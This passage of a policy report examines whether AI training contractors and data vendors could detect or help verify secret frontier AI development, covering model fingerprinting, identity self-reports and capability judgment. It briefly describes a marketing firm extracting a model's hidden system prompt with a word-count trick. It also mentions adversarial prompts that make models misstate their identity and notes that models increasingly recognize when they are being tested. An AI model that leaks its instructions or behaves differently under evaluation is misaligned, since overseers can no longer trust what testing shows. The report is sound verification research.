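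Duplicate ratings would still be useful, because raters on secret projects disagree and make careless errors as much as those on commercial ones. The program would need experts in each field it wanted the model to master, such as software, biology or military planning. It might need several per field, since one specialist's mistakes could otherwise go unnoticed. It would also need new feedback as the model changed, but a small permanent staff could provide that.

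Whether the program could work slowly depends on why it exists. A government that broke an agreement to get ahead of its rivals would be under pressure to finish quickly. Cutting the schedule from a year to three months would raise the number of full-time employees needed from 125 to 500.

### Contributor lists in verification research

Baker and colleagues, who research verification, measured the workforce behind GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini by counting the people whom OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind credited in the contributions sections of their technical papers. They use the totals to show that many people would know about large-scale AI development and might reveal a violation.

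Baker and colleagues note that their counts probably leave out vendors' staff. They also excluded outside collaborators whom the papers listed separately. The total for GPT-4 leaves out Microsoft, which provided the computing infrastructure. Gemini has more than four times as many names as GPT-4, but the companies did not use a common definition of a contributor, so Gemini did not necessarily take four times as many people.

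Adding contractors changes the totals a little or a great deal, depending on how the developer organizes the work. The table adds either the 92 full-time people from the two illustrative cases or a contractor project the size of Musen:

| Model | Core contributors | All named contributors | With 92 full-time annotators | With 5,000 contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 | 379 | 5,287 |
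| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 | 621 | 5,529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 | 1,346 | 6,254 |

Adding the 92 annotators would increase the total by 7 to 32 percent. Adding a project with 5,000 contractors would multiply the total by 5 for Gemini and by 18 for GPT-4. Neither addition is an estimate of how many people trained these models, and Musen came after all three.

Baker and colleagues warn that AI could take over more of the engineering work, leaving fewer people who might report a violation. So far, though, DeepSeek's author lists have grown, from about 260 names in December 2025 to nearly 600 in September 2026. Most of the increase was in research and engineering, which went from about 210 names to about 465.

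## Can contractors tell whose model they are training?

Contractors can often recognize a released product, such as ChatGPT, even when the vendor has hidden the client's name. An unreleased model from a developer that wants to stay hidden is much harder to identify, because most of the clues depend on resemblance to a model the contractor already knows. A contractor who asks such a model who made it, or who finds its style familiar, may confidently name the wrong company.

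### How vendors hide the client

Vendors use code names and refer vaguely to "the client." Their contracts also forbid anyone who works out who the client is from telling other people, even colleagues, according to the Chinese version of Dzieza's feature on 凤凰网. One Mercor agreement lets contractors say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Contractors are so afraid of losing work over a slip that they replace even the code names with new ones when they talk in public forums. A project called "Raven," for example, becomes "Poe."

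The ban on telling colleagues makes it harder to combine clues. One contractor may have seen a company's name in a document while another has got the model to name its maker, but they can't compare what they found without breaking the contract. Contractors may also have to guess the purpose of a task. Ernest, the contractor who marked the timing of speech in slowed-down recordings, often heard a person talking to a chatbot and putting in an occasional "mm" or "I see." He guessed that he was helping AI hold more natural conversations.

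Subcontracting puts more companies between the contractor and the developer. *Feeding the machine* describes how Scale AI asked Mercor for a thousand programmers when OpenAI, Anthropic and others were teaching their chatbots to code. An engineer whom Mercor recruited for this work was producing data for Scale, which sold it to a developer. Mercor could have named its customer truthfully and the engineer would still not have known whose model it was. (Foody later decided to cut out the middleman, after the engineers complained about missing pay.)

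A contractor working for a San Francisco vendor might assume that the client is American. That assumption will become less reliable if Mercor wins Chinese model developers as customers, which Osawa reports it plans to do.

### The Scale AI documents

The best evidence that contractors can identify clients despite code names comes from a Business Insider investigation in June 2025. Its reporters found 85 documents about Scale AI's projects that outsiders could open. They included confidential manuals for work on models from Google, Meta and xAI. Scale had given the projects code names to conceal the clients, but contractors told the reporters they could often tell who the client was. Some recognized it from the task or the wording of the instructions. Others saw a company logo in the materials or asked the model.

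A logo comes close to proving whose model it is, but it appears only when somebody has been careless, and a vendor can remove it in minutes. The task and the wording are harder to disguise, because contractors need instructions that reflect what the developer wants. However, contractors can only infer the developer's identity from them. Many companies want a chatbot that is more concise or better at arithmetic, so a contractor needs some knowledge of the industry to connect a particular weakness with a particular product.

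The investigation does not give the share of contractors who correctly identified the client. Those who had done so were more likely to have something to tell a reporter than those who had no idea, and those who had guessed wrong may never have found out. The clients were also among the world's best-known technology companies, and contractors could try their chatbots at home.

A companion article, Rollet's *Scale AI documents show Google extensively using ChatGPT* (2025), describes documents showing that work on Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini, had used answers from ChatGPT. The headline quotes the instruction "Make it BETTER than GPT." Google and Scale denied training Bard on ChatGPT's output. Google had rejected a similar allegation in 2023, when its spokesperson Chris Pappas told The Verge that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT." ShareGPT was a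 website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations.

The dispute is over whether a rival's answers were used as a standard to beat or put into the training data. A contractor may be unable to tell which. ChatGPT's answers also make it harder for a contractor to identify the client, because someone who saw them on the screen could easily have concluded that the client was OpenAI.

### Projects that barely hide the product

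Some tasks make the product obvious even when the project's name does not. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real people's conversations with ChatGPT. They pick a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, summarize what the user seems to want, and rate and critique several possible replies. The dashboard leaves out usernames but sometimes includes a summary of the user's past use of the chatbot. The instruction guides explain how to make ChatGPT flatter people less and stop presenting itself as human. Contractors on Project Lily therefore know they are working on an OpenAI product.

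A week later, Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) drew on interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. They spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press. According to one internal document, these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, twice the peak of Musen, the Instagram tagging project. If so, thousands of people at a time know, or could easily work out, that OpenAI is the client.

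Real conversations alone are not enough to identify the company behind a model. Katya graded chats with apparent users in Malaysia and Vietnam, from which she could infer that the chatbot had been released and had customers in Southeast Asia, but that would fit any of several companies.

### Asking the model

A contractor's quickest test is to ask the model who made it. This works only if the task lets contractors write their own prompts, so someone who only ranks finished answers can't try it.

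A model's reply when asked who made it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has no record of its origin to look up. It generates this answer like any other, and the name it gives depends on the text in its training data and prompt. A developer can put the right name in the post-training examples or in a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the user's message. Without either, the model is likely to give a name that is common in its training data, which may contain a lot of text written by or about ChatGPT. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, can have the same effect because the model may also pick up how the other introduces itself. Contractors are especially likely to get a wrong name because they often work with unfinished models, which the developer may not yet have taught a name.

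In an early example from 2023, a marketing agency called Loopex Digital told Android Authority that Bard had described itself as based on OpenAI's GPT-3. In a later exchange, Bard named LaMDA, Google's own model. A contractor who asked only once could have misidentified the company behind the model.

Asking a model who it is often produces a usable answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigated Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and where developers were testing unreleased models. The researchers asked the anonymous models "Who are you?" and traced 64 of 78 (82 percent) to 10 developers, though some attributions may have been wrong. They could not identify the other 14, which had names such as "kiwi" and "luca." In a different set of 41 models, *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

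*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) distinguishes models that misstate their own name from those that name the wrong creator or claim a connection with an unrelated company. Errors about the creator would matter most to someone checking whose model it is, since a wrong model name can still point to the right company.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tried to make 16 models misidentify themselves. They wrote 12 prompts that hid a question about the model's identity inside a story, a picture or an unrelated puzzle, and ran each one ten times. Models that could not read images got nine of the prompts. If a model avoided the question, another AI system followed up to three times, more directly each time. MiniMax-M2.5 claimed a false identity in 82 percent of conversations and Qwen3.5-Plus in 74 percent, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. A contractor who asked a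 plain question would probably see fewer errors, because Krishna and Jain chose prompts to provoke them.

The error rate fell sharply in newer versions, from 74 to 14 percent between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus and from 61 to 11 percent between Kimi-K2.5 and K2.6. Krishna and Jain suggest that developers had trained the later models more firmly on their identity, but they did not test this. If they are right, self-reports are becoming more reliable for commercial products, whose makers want the correct name to appear. But the developer of a secret model could use the same training to make it give a false name or no name.

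A model's self-report is most useful when other evidence confirms it. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) audited providers on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models running on many companies' computers. One provider offered Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but when asked its name, the model called itself Gemma 4, a Google model, in two of three replies. The billed token counts also matched Gemma 4. Each model splits text into tokens, or word fragments, in its own way. The provider charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three test messages, exactly the counts for Gemma 4, while Llama 4 Maverick would have used 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Contractors rarely see a bill, so they would have had only the model's self-report.

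### Recognizing a model by its writing

Models also differ in how they write, and software can detect the differences. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's answers to predict which model had written a text, then tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

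Much of the signal was in the choice of words. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall," while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on." When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words in each answer, accuracy fell only to 88.9 percent. A classifier given only the formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points, was still right 73.1 percent of the time. When another model paraphrased the answers, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still reached 91.4 percent. With one-paragraph summaries instead of paraphrases, accuracy fell to 58.1 percent.

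Closely related models are harder to tell apart. With four sizes of the same Qwen model, accuracy was 59.8 percent, compared with 25 percent by chance. A contractor could therefore have good grounds for naming the developer but not the version.

Parikh's method needs much less text. He asked 94 models questions such as "Name a smell," with a one-word answer, and repeated each question eight times to build a profile of every model. To identify an unknown model, he adds up a score for each candidate over all the answers:

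score = sum of log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is the number of times the candidate gave the same answer to that question when Parikh built its profile, N is the number of answers to the question in the profile, and V is the number of distinct answers from all the models combined, plus one. The 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a candidate out. Suppose the unknown model answers "petrichor," the smell of rain on dry ground. If candidate A gave that answer all eight times and candidate B never did, the answer is 8.1 / 0.1, or 81, times as probable under A's profile as under B's. A second equally distinctive answer would raise the ratio to 6,561. Most answers are less distinctive, but with 40 of them Parikh identified the exact model 92.5 percent of the time.

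Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tried the harder task of matching a model to its family when the family's profile contained no samples from that model.

| Study | Evidence | Possible answers | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One full answer | 5 chatbots | 97.1% | 20% |
| Sun and colleagues | One full answer | 4 sizes of one Qwen model | 59.8% | 25% |
| Parikh | 40 one-word answers | 94 models | 92.5% | 1.1% |
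| Bruckner | Repeated one-token answers | Families covering 165 models | 59.5% | 18.4% |

A contractor has no trained classifier or library of profiles, and unaided human judgment appears to be much worse. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably tell whether a person or a language model had written a news text. That is a different task from telling two chatbots apart, and the average participant made only about two judgments. Contractors may read hundreds of answers from the same model, so they could well become better at recognizing it, but nobody seems to have tested them.

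Contractors could also ask another AI system whose model it is. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading models tried to name the company whose model had written a single English text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right for at least 97 percent of the texts by models such as Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 Argon. Accuracy depended heavily on the detector. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attributed none of the texts by the same two Gemini models to Google.

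In this experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed 98.7 percent of Gemini 4 Argon's texts to Google, even though Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, 2026, three weeks before Argon. It could not have learned Argon's style from published examples, so it was probably recognizing habits that Argon shared with older Google models. A contractor with access to a good detector might therefore be able to identify an established developer's next model before its release.

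Contractors who did this on the job would risk dismissal. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Its monitoring software could expose these contractors, and pasting a client's confidential text into another company's chatbot would give Mercor another reason to dismiss them.

### When the developer is not on the list

All these methods compare an unknown model with known ones. When the true developer is missing from the comparison, many of them return the nearest match. Sun and colleagues tested this by leaving out one chatbot at a time. Without Grok among the options, their classifier attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Parikh's method would also assign a new model to its closest relative, and he has not tested a way for it to report that none of the known models match.

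Fingerprints can also work less well on models that researchers did not use to develop them. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a method based on how models split text into tokens. The method was perfect in development, but on new models it gave a result for only half the pairs of models. Among those, it identified half of the pairs from the same family.

Distillation makes contractors more likely to misidentify the model they are training. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two families apart fell from 96.5 percent before this training to 59.8 percent after it, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. If a covert program trained its model on ChatGPT's answers, contractors could wrongly believe they were working for OpenAI.

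Contractors would make a similar mistake if the model they were training was built on someone else's published model. The company Writer sells a model called Palmyra X5 under its own brand, without disclosing which earlier model, if any, it started from. Parikh compared it with Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that each model's answers were closest to the other's. Bruckner had found the same match. This does not prove that Writer started from Qwen. Even if a contractor correctly recognized Qwen, that would not identify the organization now training it, because anyone can download an open model.

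On March 11, 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a developer's name. Baptista reported for Reuters in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) that many people suspected it was DeepSeek's next system. In tests by Reuters, the chatbot described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" with training data up to May 2025. A week after the model appeared, Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of smartphones and electric cars, admitted that it was the developer (RTHK, *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'*, 2026).

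People who suspected that DeepSeek had made Hunter Alpha were wrong about the company but right that it was Chinese. The country might matter more to a verifier, since agreements bind states. But Hunter Alpha's self-description was no more reliable than any other model's, and a government that wanted to hide its role could train a model to give a false country of origin. Models developed outside China can also inherit habits from the Chinese open models they are built on.

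Contractors could most easily recognize a covert program if a well-known developer secretly continued its existing line of models, because they could compare the new model with the developer's earlier ones. A new state laboratory would have no earlier models for comparison. Its contractors might notice that the model was unfamiliar, but unfamiliar models, such as those 14 unidentified ones on Chatbot Arena, are common.

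### Project Maven

Contractors who label images may never interact with a model, which leaves them even fewer clues. In October 2017, Google sent satellite images to the labeling company CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight), with instructions for identifying the objects in them. The work was for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to help Air Force analysts sort through drone video and choose targets. The Intercept (2019) found that the crowdworkers who labeled the images did not know they were working for Google or the military.

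Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, told The Intercept that customers could choose whether to identify themselves to contractors and that "most of the time, it's kept anonymous." One former worker said contractors usually got some reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product so that machines could recognize it, but not the name of the company receiving the data. Another recalled learning the client's identity in only a handful of cases, typically academic studies.

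The arrangement hid both Google and the Pentagon from workers. A worker who noticed Google's name in the instructions would have identified the client correctly but still had no reason to suspect the Pentagon, because Google makes maps and labeling buildings in satellite images would have looked like routine work for the company.

After Google's employees learned the project's purpose, several resigned, others openly challenged the company's leaders, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract after the first phase. But Pleskow was not aware of any discontent among Figure Eight's workers, even after the project became public. They may have cared less, or had less power to object, but many probably never learned that they had taken part.

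## Can contractors tell how capable the model is?

A contractor can see what a model gets right without knowing who owns it, so contractors' reports can be good evidence that a model can do at least certain tasks. Contractors are much less able to judge how good a model is at its best, because the developer chooses which version they see, and some never see the model at all. They learn the most about a model when the vendor pays them to make it fail.

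### What each kind of task exposes

Developers often collect feedback on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, which may be much weaker than the finished model. They don't publish which versions they send to contractors, so the third column below is inferred from how each task works.

| Task | What the contractor sees | Version of the model | What it shows about ability |
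|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts and ideal answers without a model | Only the instructions | None | What the developer wants the model to learn |
| Ranking two answers | Two samples, usually from the model in training | Often a weak checkpoint | Which answer is better, and a minimum level of ability |
| Finding questions the model fails | Replies to the contractor's own questions, over many attempts | Usually a recent version, near the limit of its ability | Where the model fails, and how hard its failures are to find |
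| Grading long agent runs | The steps and files from a whole task | Any version, often in one attempt among many | Whether the model can finish professional work |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Replies to requests for forbidden help | Any version, sometimes with safeguards that hide its best performance | A correct answer demonstrates the ability, but a refusal shows little |

Chris, the television writer, accepted a job writing an entire science-fiction screenplay for a large AI company, according to 凤凰网. He could tell from the job that the company wanted screenplays, but not how well its model could already write one. Futurism quotes Katie Williams, a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor and joked about training AI "to take my job someday." Contractors who caption a clip see only the clip itself, and would have to rate clips made by AI to learn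 what a video model can do.

Contractors who rank answers see the model's output, but both answers usually come from the same model, so choosing the better one does not show how the model compares with others. A contractor who stayed through several rounds of training might notice a large improvement, but small ones are hard to detect. If a new version beats the old one in 55 percent of comparisons, a contractor who compared them 100 times would expect it to win 55. But an equally good version would win 55 or more about 18 percent of the time by luck. With 1,000 comparisons, it would win 550 or more by luck less than 0.1 percent of the time.

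Contractors can learn more from an agent run, because they can open the spreadsheet or report the model produced and check whether a client would accept it. But a contractor who sees only a few runs may not learn what the model can do. If an agent succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time and a contractor grades three attempts, there is a 73 percent chance that all three fail. The developer, which may run the same task hundreds of times, would know that the model can sometimes do it.

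A contractor who tests for dangerous abilities may learn more about the model's safeguards than about its knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin might be unable to, or might have learned to decline. If it does answer, someone with the right training has to check whether the instructions would work.

### Finding questions the model can't answer

Contractors see a model's ability most clearly when they write stumpers, which are questions meant to make the model fail. The contractor chooses the question, knows what a good answer looks like, sees the reply and keeps trying until the model gets something wrong. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for problems that their model can't yet solve, so a contractor on those projects who can't find a failure has nothing to submit.

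The work gets slower as the model improves:

average attempts per stumper = 1 ÷ failure rate

Suppose it takes 20 minutes to write a question and check the reply. If the model fails half of a contractor's questions, finding one failure takes two attempts on average, or 40 minutes. If it fails one in ten, the search takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. The retail specialist in Dzieza's feature eventually had three and a half hours for each task, so a search that long would leave ten minutes for the ideal answer and the rubric. Contractors in this position can tell from the longer searches, without a benchmark, that the model has become harder to beat.

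Contractors who find a model harder to defeat can still be wrong about the reason. The retail specialist, who was trying to defeat a model by having it build an inventory dashboard, got less and less time for each task, which makes the job harder even if the model stays the same. Contractors also run out of ideas. And since developers train on the failures that contractors find, a model may improve on those kinds of question and very little elsewhere.

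Stumpers can also make a model look worse than it is. Contractors get paid for finding its mistakes, so they collect and remember them, including strange ones that are little evidence of how it performs on ordinary work.

The end of a project is a weaker sign that the model has improved. In a passage quoted by Longreads, Dzieza expects any particular job to last only until machines can "successfully mimic it." Some projects may well end for this reason, but a contractor can't tell which. Mercor, for example, ended Musen and then restarted the same work under another name.

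A developer could also keep its best model away from contractors by having them write questions that stump an older public model, then training the secret model on the results. The contractors would truthfully describe the public model and know nothing about the secret one. The data would be less useful, though, since many of the questions would be too easy for the secret model and few would target its weaknesses.

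### The Berkeley mathematics meeting

The best-known attempt by experts to beat a model took place in Berkeley, California, on May 17 and 18, 2025. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* invited mathematicians to finish research-level problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark built from unpublished questions. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes how 30 of them, in groups of six, tried to write problems they could solve but OpenAI's o4-mini could not. Each such problem was worth $7,500. Participants had agreed to discuss the questions only on the encrypted messaging app Signal, to keep them out of any model's training data.

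Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting, gave o4-mini a problem that experts in the field would recognize as an open question suitable for a PhD. The model spent two minutes on the related literature, tried a simpler version of the problem, and reached a correct solution about ten minutes after starting. "I was not prepared to be contending with an LLM like this," Ono said. By the end of the weekend, the group of 30 mathematicians had found ten problems that the model could not solve.

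Ono was surprised even though Epoch AI had already measured the model. Earlier systems had solved less than 2 percent of the FrontierMath questions they attempted, while o4-mini was solving about 20 percent by April 2025. Trying to beat the model apparently impressed Ono much more than the benchmark score had. But the score was better evidence of how much models had improved, since it came from hundreds of questions and other people could check it.

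The mathematicians also had advantages that few contractors share. They knew which model they were testing, could watch its reasoning as it worked, and were among the world's best judges of the result. A contractor with a bachelor's degree in mathematics might not have been able to tell Ono's problem from a textbook exercise, or a correct solution from a convincing but wrong one.

### Anonymous models on public sites

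Developers sometimes release a model to the public under a code name before they announce it. These releases are a natural experiment in what people can work out from a model's answers. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, counted 20 of them from nine developers in 2025 and 2026. Three that appeared on OpenRouter in 2026 attracted much speculation. Two of those three came from Zhipu, a Chinese developer also called Z.ai, which makes the GLM series of models.

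| Code name | Appeared | Early popular guesses | Actual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February 6 | DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.2 or a version of Claude | Zhipu's GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | March 11 | DeepSeek V4 | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, in an early test build |
| Ox Alpha | August 20 | A Google Gemini model | Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash |

The early popular guesses were wrong in all three cases. People who looked more closely identified Zhipu as the likely developer of both Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha before the company confirmed it. Three famous cases are too few to show how often such guesses are right, and some developers are never identified. Xi found one model that had been anonymous for more than eight months.

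Many of the clues had nothing to do with the quality of the answers. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, Pony Alpha's arrival fitted Zhipu's announced release schedule, and some people noticed that 2026 was the Year of the Horse. The model also called itself GLM in reply to some prompts. People suspected that Ox Alpha came from Google because several Google employees had started posting vague hints, according to DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*. DEJAN, a marketing company, got the model to repeat its hidden instructions by asking how many words were in the previous message. The instructions told it to identify itself only as "ox-alpha," from an undisclosed organization. Xi reports that users tried about 300 times to make it reveal its maker and got no credible answer.

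Even specialists disagreed about who built Hunter Alpha. One engineer told Reuters that its reasoning style was probably the strongest evidence that DeepSeek built it, because that style is "hard to disguise." Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, correctly thought it was probably not DeepSeek V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing systems. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reports that a former DeepSeek researcher, Luo Fuli, ran the Xiaomi team that built it. That connection could explain a resemblance to DeepSeek's models, though nobody has shown that it does.

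The most reliable method was to measure how the service behaved. Xi compared Ox Alpha's limits on input and output length with those in OpenRouter's catalog, which narrowed 422 candidates to six. Xi then sent identical texts to Ox Alpha and other models and compared their token counts. Ox Alpha's count was always 75 higher than that of its close relatives in the GLM series, which suggests that they split text the same way and that Ox Alpha had a longer hidden prompt. Short texts alone would have produced three false matches. On August 23, three days before the announcement, the results pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, but Xi did not predict that it would be the smaller Flash version.

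Another tester, who posts as unclecode, found that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of nine measures. In documentation quoted by SiliconANGLE, unclecode warned that such matches "prove shared infrastructure, not identity," since one company can run different models on the same system.

These methods identify a model's family but don't measure its ability. Users who tried to judge Ox Alpha's size from its answers were misled. According to DEJAN, they said it had a distinct "big model feel." TechNode reports that it has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active at a time. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* compares this with 744 billion and 40 billion for the earlier GLM-5.2. The users' impression had some basis, since 320 billion parameters is still large, but they could not tell that Zhipu had more than halved its model's size. This matters because smaller models usually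 take less computing power to train on the same amount of text.

Users of Hunter Alpha could see on its profile page that it had one trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) of up to a million tokens. Vendors have no reason to give contractors such figures. Xiaomi later described the model as an "early internal test build," so its users, like many contractors, had been judging an unfinished version.

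Many people clearly found the models useful. Pony Alpha processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, and Hunter Alpha had processed more than a trillion by the time Xiaomi identified the model as its own. Both were free, though, and an engineer told Reuters that free access was part of why Hunter Alpha stood out.

Users of these sites could ask anything, repeat a test as often as they liked, try the same question on hundreds of other models and discuss the results in public. If they couldn't estimate a model's size, a contractor who sees a few answers and isn't allowed to discuss them with colleagues is unlikely to do better.

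### How well people judge strong models

Experts can rank models accurately if they have enough time and still outperform the models. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours, or nearly ten hours per question, grading six leading models on 413 difficult questions about decisions that European executives face. Using detailed checklists as well as overall scores, they ranked Anthropic's Fable 5 above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, in that order. The best models solved about half of the questions, while human experts solved more than 90 percent.

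*EuroExec* concluded that no automatic measure yet matches human evaluation on such tasks. In its own results, however, a language model acting as judge put these four models in the same order as the human graders did, so the gap looks smaller for ranking models. The human graders were marking work below their own standard, so the experiment does not show whether they could rank two models that were both better than they were.

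People have more trouble telling how capable a model is once its work looks as good as an expert's. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on whether people can recognize AI-generated content, includes several studies of professionals. Forty-five psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell advice written by AI from advice written by experts. Spine surgeons reading personal statements for training posts did no better, and university instructors identified machine-generated student questions at close to chance. The surgical study had only eight reviewers, and the teaching study had seven instructors. These studies also tested whether people could recognize the author, which is different from judging quality. A clinician might not know who wrote two pieces of advice but still see that one was dangerous.

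A contractor who can't distinguish a model's answer from a good colleague's can report that the model has reached that colleague's level. To tell how far beyond that level the model has gone, the contractor would need harder questions with answers that someone else could check.

Confident writing makes a model's capability harder to judge. Yang Hui He, a mathematician quoted in the Scientific American article, worried that people would trust o4-mini too much, and said it had mastered "proof by intimidation" because it stated everything with such confidence. A contractor who can't follow an argument may grade it on tone instead. Training on such grades can make a model seem more capable to its raters without making it more capable.

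Public ranking sites compensate for the weakness of individual judgments by collecting many of them. Contrary Research reports that LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, had gathered more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models by September 2025. Each vote compares two models, so the average is around 17,000 comparisons per model. A contractor who ranks 50 pairs a day would need most of a year to make that many, and those comparisons would still reflect only one person's taste.

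### What contractors could attest to under an agreement

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments might verify an agreement to restrict AI chips and research in order to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft agreement it starts from would let companies keep running their existing models. If a contractor reported that a model gave excellent answers, that would not show a violation, because the answers might have come from a permitted model.

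Contractors could do almost nothing to help enforce a limit on the computing power used in training. They never see the chips, and the example of Ox Alpha suggests that they can't infer a model's size from its answers. A model can also improve without exceeding the limit, as OLMoE did when the Allen Institute revised its post-training.

Contractors would find it almost as difficult to help with a ban on research into new capabilities, at least where the ban covered algorithms. A contractor who ranks two answers can't see which training method produced them. The experiments behind a new method may also be very small. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

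Contractors would know much more about training data, because they make it. Scher suggests that an agreement might restrict which subjects the data covers, how much of it AI generates, or which models may generate it. A contractor who had written chip design problems could report that confidently, regardless of how well the model solved them. Whether the work violated the agreement would depend on its purpose, since the same problems might be used only to test an existing model. No single contractor could tell whether a developer was following a rule about proportions. Scher mentions a possible rule that code make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data, but a programmer who writes coding tasks would not know what the rest of the data contains.

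Contractors could help most in enforcing a ban on particular abilities, such as scoring high on tests of AI research or designing a pathogen. A biologist who received a correct and complete protocol from a model could attest that it had the ability, but a hundred failures would not show that the model lacked it, because a better prompt or further training might bring it out. Scher notes that even professional evaluators cannot currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

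Scher also proposes that inspectors test models for improvements that permitted work can't explain. Such an improvement would only justify further investigation, because researchers can't yet reliably predict how training changes will affect a model's abilities. The larger problem is that inspectors can't test a model they don't know about. Contractors on a secret project would have access to the model, even if they didn't realize what they were testing.

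A contractor's evidence would be strongest if they had kept the questions and answers, because inspectors can't test a memory that the answers were impressive. With those records, inspectors could put the same questions to every permitted model, giving each one several attempts and the same tools the unknown model had. If all of them failed where the unknown model had succeeded, the inspectors would have good reason to look for a new model. If the contractor had asked the same question in March and in June and only the June answer was correct, that would suggest someone was still training the model, although the developer might have switched to a different existing one. Keeping such records would break most contracts, and the vendor's monitoring software might detect it.

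## What do vendors know and leak?

Vendor staff know the client's name and other details that they keep from contractors. They also have the contract, the specifications, the schedule of orders and the client's complaints about its model. An outsider with all of this information could work out what a developer is trying to build and roughly when, though not how much computing power it is using. Hackers and reporters have already obtained some such records.

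### What vendor staff can see

A project manager sees the whole order, of which each contractor sees only a handful of tasks. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a set of tests for which Mercor assembled 256 professionals, who each spent five to ten days building simulated companies. The people running the project knew which professions it covered and what the tests were meant to measure.

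The contract identifies the buyer, or at least whoever is paying. It can also show how much the buyer values an ability. A training environment that realistically copies a workplace chat program costs around $300,000, and Dagher reports that environments sold exclusively to one customer cost four to five times as much as shared ones. At that ratio, an exclusive version of the chat environment would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million. A developer that pays so much extra probably thinks its rivals lack the same data and would benefit from having it.

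Specifications describe what the developer wants its next model to do, sometimes before the public hears of it. Mercor's first big project was for deep research, a type of agent that searches many sources and writes a report, according to Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Staff on that project knew a client was investing heavily in such agents. A specification for chip design problems or AI research experiments would interest a verifier more, because an agreement might restrict those subjects.

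A vendor can roughly infer a developer's training schedule from the volume and timing of its orders. A vendor that supplied all 14 stages of Meta's preference data for Llama 2 could have seen when each one started. A large rush order suggests that the developer has a new model version ready for feedback, though it could also mean that another vendor failed to deliver.

A developer's complaints are probably a vendor's best evidence about the model's ability. Dagher describes developers running experiments, finding what the model still can't do and coming back for more data to fill the gap. A year of these requests amounts to a dated list of the model's weaknesses. If the developer stops requesting spreadsheet data, the model may have become good at spreadsheets, or the developer may have moved the work elsewhere.

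Vendors can also test their data on their own models. Mercor reported in September 2026 that it had used 1,928 specialist-written tasks to post-train an open Qwen model from Alibaba. On a separate benchmark of 480 tasks, the share the model solved in a single attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Results like these let vendor staff guess how much similar data would help a client, even if they never see the client's model, though a stronger model might gain much less.

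Epoch AI found that companies making training environments don't always know how customers use them. One founder could not say whether clients mostly trained models in the environments directly or used them to generate examples of good work for models to imitate. A developer can also divide an order among several vendors so that none sees all of it. But by one count that Dagher cites, four American companies have more than 75 percent of the market, so an inspector with access to those four could examine most commercial orders.

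### Google and Scale AI

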